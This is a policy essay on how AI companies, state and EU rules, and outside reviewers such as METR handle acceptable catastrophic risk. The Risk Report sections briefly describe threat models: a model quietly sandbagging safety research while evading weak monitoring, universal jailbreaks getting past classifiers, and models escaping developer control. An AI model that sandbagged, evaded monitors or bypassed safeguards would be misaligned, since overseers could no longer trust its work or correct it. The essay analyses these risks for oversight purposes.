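In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. A 1973 GM memo had valued a human life at $200,000 and the prevention of fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank to a safer place would have cost $8.59.

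In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Viscusi (2015) calculates that with a proper value for a life, then about $7 million, the safety benefit of moving the tank would have been about $77 per car. A sound analysis would therefore have favoured moving it. Yet Viscusi thinks that verdicts like this one led carmakers to stop analysing risk. In 2014, GM recalled millions of cars over ignition switches linked to at least thirteen deaths. The company had told officials to avoid the word "defect", and Viscusi found no sign that it had weighed the costs and risks of the switch. The link to the verdicts is an inference, since carmakers have other reasons to discourage talk of defects.

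Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, surveyed 489 jury-eligible people to find out whether a good analysis would protect a company. Each read one version of a case in which a carmaker had rejected a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. Participants learned that courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. They then read standard jury instructions and said whether they would add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

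In some versions the company had done no analysis, and in others it had compared the cost with a value for each life, using either the $800,000 from court awards or the $3 million that the federal road safety agency used at the time. Viscusi (2002) tested two more versions in a smaller follow-up with 206 people.

| What the company had done | Share in favour of punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
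| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the government's figure fared worst, even though it valued lives more highly than the one that relied on court awards. Viscusi suggests that the figure served as an anchor, and that jurors who wanted to push the company to care more about safety felt they had to name a larger sum than it had used. The explanation in the follow-up brought the median award back to $1 million, so it only cancelled the penalty for having done the analysis.

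These results may exaggerate the danger in real courts. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised the group of mock-jury studies that includes Viscusi's. Exxon had paid for much of that research and cited it while appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In several of the experiments, participants read a page or less, most of it favourable to the injured person, whereas real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and deliberate. Punitive awards are also rare. Vidmar counted about 23 a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, about 7% of them in product liability cases.

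The experiment also differed slightly from publishing a risk threshold, because the carmaker had put a monetary value on lives and declined to pay to save them, while an AI company would state a probability. A lawyer could still tell a jury that the company had decided in advance that some number of deaths was acceptable, and jurors might react in the same way. But keeping the limit secret would offer little protection, since the GM memo was internal and still reached the jury. A company that feared lawsuits above all would do better never to write down a limit, but its staff would then have nothing to compare their risk estimates with.

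Viscusi's remedy is a legal safe harbour. If a company's analysis used the government's method and value for a life, and showed that a safety measure was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence but the other side could not introduce it. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favoured the measure and the company left it out. A similar rule could protect only those AI companies that stated a risk limit and kept to it. The rule would need an official method for estimating the risk, or at least an official view of which limits are reasonable. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by choosing a very high limit.

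## What do AI companies now say about the risk they accept?

Most large AI companies now describe the disasters they want to prevent, but none of the twelve that SaferAI examined in 2025 had stated what probability of disaster it would accept. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the safety frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not promised one.

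### How the companies scored

SaferAI's researchers used the method of Campos and colleagues to draw up 65 criteria, then scored every company on each from 0% to 100%. A framework that omits a subject gets 0%, one that covers it with limited information gets 25%, and one that covers it well with minor gaps gets 75%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought most important.

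| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
| The other eight | 8% to 24% | Below 10% |

To score well on risk tolerance, a company must describe the harm it will not accept, give a probability for it and explain how it chose that level. Eight of the twelve companies scored at least 25% for the description. Meta scored highest, with 75%, because it lists outcomes to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Meta scored only 10% for the probability, for saying that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on its tolerance or justifying departures from other industries' norms.

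The percentages are less reliable than they look. The SaferAI study measures companies against SaferAI's own framework, a standard its researchers call aspirational, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the document that came third overall. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% overall, compared with SaferAI's 21%, because it also counted factors such as safety research. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so a company with careful private practices and a vague public document would score badly. However, readers can confirm the absence of a probability from the documents themselves, because that finding doesn't depend on how a rater weights the criteria.

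### Numbers for harm, but not for its probability

Some frameworks do contain numbers that measure harm. The table shows what four companies said in the versions that SaferAI assessed.

| Company | What it said about unacceptable harm or risk |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. |
| xAI | Its threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. |
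| Meta | It lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" and aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels". |
| Google DeepMind | Its capability thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition of either term. |

The figures from OpenAI and xAI define which events count as severe, but do not limit how likely such an event may be. One company could adopt xAI's figure of 100 deaths and release a model with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of causing that many, while another using the same figure might accept no more than a 1 in a million chance. For the same reason, xAI's lower figure does not show that it is more cautious than OpenAI.

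Google DeepMind was unusually direct about its thresholds for misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It called them "exploratory" and said "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". xAI also had not set a risk tolerance for loss of control over AI.

Most of the other numbers describe what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, had a threshold for AI that improves AI, which a model would reach by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The threshold is precise, but it doesn't specify how much danger such a model would create. No company had set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse could fail, such as 1% of attempts to get around them.

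It was also unclear when companies would stop developing or running a model. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its listed scenarios. This limited only the marginal risk, meaning the risk Meta's model added, so the promise would not apply if a rival's model already made the same attack possible, however dangerous Meta's model was.

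A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft had stated the thresholds.

### What OpenAI has added since

OpenAI has published several further documents on risk in 2026, but its main policy is still the *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as the foundation of its approach. Under the policy, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next level, "Critical", it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept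 or reject its advice.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could break into many well-defended systems by finding and exploiting new security flaws, with little human direction, if it had the right tools and access. The company said that this required stronger safeguards. Critics could ask whether those safeguards worked as described, but they had no published limit to compare the remaining risk with. OpenAI therefore judged for itself whether it had "sufficiently" reduced the risk.

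OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules and takes its definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk from them. The trade site Blockport reported, in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, that the framework covers incidents that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. OpenAI therefore uses at least two measures of severity to define very severe harm, one that starts at about 50 deaths and another that starts in the thousands.

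OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes isolated environments for research models, alignment tests, internal monitoring and safeguards against misuse. It also describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A fast emergency stop is worth having, but to estimate risk from its speed, OpenAI would also need to know how often staff would notice a problem in time to use it.

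OpenAI's interest in safety cases is the change most likely to make a company decide how much risk it accepts. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In September OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. A company that writes a safety case has to choose a standard for acceptable risk, at least privately, because the argument cannot reach its conclusion without one.

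### Why Anthropic dropped its promise of acceptable risk

Anthropic has changed its position more openly than the others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes its earlier policies as committing it to reduce the absolute risk of its models to "acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. Anthropic had also promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Together, these commitments implied a pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic did not say what probability of catastrophe was acceptable, but it had accepted that some level of risk would oblige it to stop.

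Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most advanced models, the industry recommendations include security strong enough to resist very capable attackers and a strong argument that the models will not cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

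Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, so if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

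Whether a pause by a careful company would backfire depends on how much the company influences its rivals. For example, if the careful company adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe and a careless rival adds 2, the total falls from 2.5 points to 2 when the careful company stops and the rival carries on as before. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk by more than a quarter, perhaps because the rival no longer has good safety research to copy or a safer competitor to match. That could happen, but a company that relies on this argument could publish an estimate of how large the effect would be.

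All developers can also use the same argument at the same time, which could produce the "boiling frog" effect that Williams and colleagues describe. The SaferAI study shows that Anthropic's change was less abrupt than the company's summary suggests. The 2025 policy already had an exception. If another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would be small. Version 3.0 made this exception the starting point for the whole policy.

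Anthropic has retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. The table summarises those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. "Highly capable" models are those that could fully replace the company's researchers at competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
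|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

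The first two rows don't cover a close race against at least one careless competitor, in which Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. This situation led it to change the policy, and is probably where the public would most want to know its limit. Anthropic could have kept the old promise with an exception for such a race, and to some extent the first two rows do that. But they apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it often won't have that evidence.

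In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and state whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its work justify the risks. If it judges that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it proceeds partly because its own work adds little to that risk, it must also describe the competition, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and promote regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

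GovAI's verdict on version 3.0 was mixed, which seems right. The company replaced a promise that was too vague to enforce with a regular public account of its reasoning, which may well be more informative. But the old promise suggested a limit on risk, while the company can meet its new duty to explain at any level of risk.

The missing limit also makes later changes hard to judge. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological or chemical weapons concerned harm "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May, the company rewrote it to cover models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. These changes may be improvements, and Anthropic lists them in a public changelog. But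 without a stated tolerance, a reader can't easily tell whether a new threshold measures the same danger better or allows more of it.

### How a Risk Report reaches its verdict

The first full report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. It gives a rating for each of four dangers.

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them, raising the odds of a later catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" |
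| Automated research speeds up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power or lets AI systems cause catastrophe | "Very low" |
| People with limited resources use AI to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-equipped groups use AI to create new types of these weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

For sabotage, Anthropic first argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had no consistent dangerous goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests that showed this. It then set out eight ways sabotage could lead towards catastrophe. For each, it considered how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the misbehaviour would be, and how strong the obstacles were.

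One of the eight is that the model deliberately does poor work on safety research. It could write buggy code or propose unpromising experiments, and each could pass for an ordinary mistake. But to do catastrophic damage, it would have to do this very often without its safety work looking suspiciously worse than its other work. Anthropic found that the model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to do this, and counted that finding as a strong obstacle. It rated monitoring as a weak one, because a model might underperform without writing down any reasoning that revealed this. It also thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely to make any one experiment take more than four times as long, because people still took part in all the critical work.

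This argument is specific enough for an expert to dispute each step. The difficulty comes when Anthropic has to combine eight verbal judgements into a single rating. An author could reasonably call a pathway "unlikely" whether its probability was 0.5% or 0.001%. If the eight pathways were independent, the total risk would be about 4% in the first case and less than 0.01% in the second. The February summary does not attach a probability to any of the four ratings.

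The argument about known weapons includes a numerical prediction about Anthropic's safeguards. The company uses classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It worries most about "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past the filters on almost any question. In 2025 it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. By February it knew of no such public jailbreaks in at least the previous six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that outside testers had reported to it.

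That prediction is testable, and most companies don't offer one that is. But it covers only how well the filters hold up, not how that affects the chance of an attack. Anthropic found it hard to estimate from its models' strong test results how much the models would help someone carry out a complex project over several months. It did not know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagreed about how much of the work depends on hands-on knowledge that a chatbot can't easily teach.

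Anthropic does use numbers when it thinks about harm. It gave priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. This is a relative measure, so an increase of half could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%. In a footnote on how it chooses which dangers to study, Anthropic also says that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. It could publish these estimates beside its ratings, with wide ranges and an explanation of why readers shouldn't trust them too much.

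In Anthropic's Risk Report, "absolute" risk means the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a useful test of whether the company's standards would be good enough for everyone, but it is not an estimate of the risk the public actually faces, because some developers may have weaker safeguards.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the danger from misaligned models four times in less than a year, under slightly different names and for different sets of models.

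| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026, update on the model Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating as practice for later obligations and came with an outside review. In the April update, Anthropic said the risk had risen but kept the label "very low", which evidently covers more than one level of risk. Readers could not tell how much the risk had risen or how close it was to the next category. The company added that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards "if we are to keep risks low".

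Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also said that it had no plans to release Model 2, a more powerful internal model, but that it was not slowing development broadly.

The change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the yearly risk rose tenfold from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which many people might still tolerate, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which would alarm most regulators of dangerous industries.

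Even careful readers can lose track of such ratings. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), states that the rating for automated research "stays" at "low", but the February summary rated it "very low". The post adds that the company was less confident than before, because its models had begun to max out the best tests. It also reports a worse assessment for known chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters. If the August rating for automated research was "low", it had risen too, and readers relying on the post would have missed the change. That mistake would be harder to make with a published scale, such as "low means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year".

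The verbal ratings still have some value. They show the direction of change, and Anthropic published one that made the company look worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was at first sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition disclosed much that the company did not have to reveal, "some of it rather alarming". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report also sets out its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about weapons and automated research, which gives critics more to examine. Readers would learn less from a precise number with no supporting argument.

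Under Anthropic's current policy, a change in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" does not by itself require the company to do anything. The policy does require further public explanation if the absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead on the grounds that its own marginal contribution is small. It does not specify how probable a catastrophe has to be for the risk to count as high, nor does it require a high risk to stop a release.

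### Is a cost-benefit judgement a risk appetite?

In February, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits it described come from being a frontier company, which it said lets it steer AI towards valuable uses such as medical research, develop safety practices that others may copy, and inform governments and the public. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for non-profits and safety methods that other developers now use. It did not claim that its position was worth preserving whatever the consequences. The company put little weight on the argument about benefits because it rated the risks as low, but said the argument "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise".

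A cost-benefit test is a criterion for accepting risk, so in a loose sense it is part of a risk appetite. Under this test, Anthropic will impose some danger on the public if it believes that society gains more than it loses. The public can't learn from the test how much danger that could be, because the amount depends on the benefits.

Suppose a company believes its models save 1,000 lives a year. If it counts only expected deaths, it could accept a yearly chance of up to 1 in 1,000 of an accident that kills a million people. If the models later save 2,000 lives a year, it could accept up to 1 in 500. The risk it accepts would double under the same rule. Britain's safety regulators also weigh costs against benefits, but only for risks below a fixed upper limit.

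One of the main benefits Anthropic claims is its influence on an industry that might otherwise be less safe. The more dangerous its rivals become, the more valuable that influence looks, and the more risk its test would allow Anthropic to take. The company could guard against this by naming a level of absolute risk above which it would stop regardless of the benefits, or by publishing the values it assigned to the risks and benefits. Currently, an outsider who disagrees with the conclusion can't tell whether Anthropic sees less risk than they do, sees more benefit, or is more willing to trade one for the other.

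Anthropic probably comes closest to stating its general risk appetite in its industry recommendations, which aim to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". This would be more informative if the company defined "low" and promised to keep risks that low.

### What investors learn instead

In October 2026 Anthropic published a share prospectus, the document a company must provide when it offers shares to the public. Its 93 pages of risk factors warn buyers about what could reduce the value of their investment. That would include a new tax on data centres or the loss of a large customer, even if nobody was hurt. It would also include an attack carried out with the help of the company's models, because lawsuits, lost sales and new regulation could follow.

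Shareholders can normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, so a disaster that bankrupts the company costs them the same whether it kills a thousand people or a million. Even a perfect account of the risk to investors would therefore not show how much risk to everyone else the company is willing to accept.

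## What must AI companies publish by law, and who checks it?

California, New York and the European Union all regulate frontier AI, but none requires a company to tell the public what probability of catastrophe it will accept. The European rules come closest, because companies that sign up to them must set criteria for acceptable risk. However, companies can base these criteria on what a model can do, and they show the full version only to regulators.

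### What companies promised in Seoul

The promise closest to a published risk appetite was voluntary. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish its thresholds for intolerable risk in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

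The commitments did not require thresholds to include a likelihood, and companies mostly used capability thresholds instead. No one was responsible for checking the frameworks or had the power to punish a company that never wrote one.

### Three sets of rules

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version copies much of the Californian law. The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by voluntarily following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The table covers the code's chapter on safety and security.

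| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million of yearly revenue | Essentially the same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | The safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce the risk |
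| What only an authority sees | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and summaries of the risk from models used inside the company | Incident reports within 72 hours, and similar summaries | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Must the company state an acceptable level of risk? | No | No | Yes, but it can do so in terms of capabilities |
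| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025. The AI Act set August 2026 as the start of fines |

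New York and California have identical requirements for frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The main differences are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write detailed rules, so New York could eventually require more than California does. It shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

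The states define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Like the figures from OpenAI and xAI, the definition sets a precise threshold for severity but none for probability. It describes the required likelihood only as "material".

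Under the European code, a signatory divides each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of likelihood. At least one tier must be one that its model has not reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, includes a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. For example, it could decide that the risk from biological weapons is acceptable until a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen. This would count as a criterion for acceptable risk even though it includes no probability. The EU's AI Office, which receives the full framework, could ask what probability the company had in mind, but the public would see only a summary.

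California and New York both considered banning models that posed an unacceptable risk, but dropped the idea. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the amendments removed it. That standard would have been vague, but it would have let a court decide that a company had accepted too much risk. An official analysis for the California State Assembly said the state's present law, SB 53, takes a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Under the two states' present laws, a court can only decide whether a company misdescribed its risk, failed to report something or broke its own rules.

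### Promises the law can enforce

In California, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaks the law, and critics have already alleged such breaches. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one company's framework limits the yearly risk of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, while another's requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" it. If both release a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The first company could also have avoided the breach by changing its framework beforehand, because the law allows changes if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

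Readers can't always tell which promises the law covers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. If the company broke a promise made only in that policy, it might not have violated the framework it published for the state.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that called its risk "low" while its staff privately estimated 10% might violate this rule. The attorney general would first have to establish what "low" meant, which would be much easier if the company had defined it.

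The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while the maximum European fine for the same company is $600 million. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

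None of this guarantees that anyone outside a company checks its risk assessment. California requires a company's framework to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to use any. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. Signatories of the European code must have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

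A federal law could displace the state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill, based on the proposed Frontier Act, to be stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 also voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

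### How external review works at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has an unusually detailed procedure for external review. It requires a full review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for an outside safety researcher to judge whether the conclusions were right. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much.

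Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 Risk Report, and thought it should at least ask for one for the next report.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, but needs the trust's approval. The reviewer must know how tests of dangerous abilities can give misleading results. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers that depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation.

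Reviewers see the whole report except for anything Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic may redact more from the public version, including trade secrets, personal information and details that could help an attacker, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Reviewers comment on the report's evidence, reasoning and conclusions, and on whether the redactions are justified. They can't reveal confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

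The timing of external review limits what it can change. The chief executive and the responsible officer approve the report, decide what to do about development and deployment, and then send the report to the board and the trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. If the executives approved a report on 1 March and sent it to the board the same day, the review might not appear until early April, and the models could be in use throughout. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but the reviewers would still only be advising.

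Employees provide another check. Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 of them, and employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Until July 2026, the company had promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, but those staff now receive a lightly redacted one. About once a year, a third party also examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

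### What METR found when it checked

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done most of the published reviews. Its first two, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's reports on sabotage by AI models. METR had access to unredacted versions of both reports.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate AI research. The company treated that ability as an early sign of whether AI could automate research in other dangerous fields. Because the model had already reached the top of most of the tests that might have measured this ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the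 Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains.

The crucial question in the employee survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if everyone had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that they thought the chance was negligible.

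Five of the 16 people surveyed first gave an answer that implied a higher chance. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Checking only the alarming answers also biases a survey, because it would miss anyone who had misread the question in the other direction and ticked "unlikely" by mistake.

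Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, so the correct result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. The wording of the survey may also have influenced people. In the opening lines, the company told staff that it would use the survey to help rule the higher danger level in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

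METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Those programmers overrated the AI, while the error that would matter here is underrating it, but the trial shows how far people can misjudge their own work with these tools.

The argument itself also had a problem, because AI progress could speed up dramatically, and cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about, even if AI could not replace researchers completely. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction.

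METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. With only the report's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Nobody could have had the evidence from public use when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but the case it published did not justify its confidence.

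METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and either an answer option for a chance below 1% or a space to enter any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

In May, METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood in late April and one that assumed Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer. METR advised readers to use the first. The correction would make the survey result accurate, but it would not fix the coarse answers or the gap in the argument. Anthropic had the power to veto publication, which would have left readers no public text to examine, but it neither vetoed nor redacted anything. METR said it wanted to limit this power to redactions in future.

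### When the best evidence is secret

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR while Anthropic still had a veto. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's.

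The first results appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A similar dispute over the main threshold for automated research would affect whether external review was compulsory, because under the policy Anthropic decides when a model has crossed that threshold.

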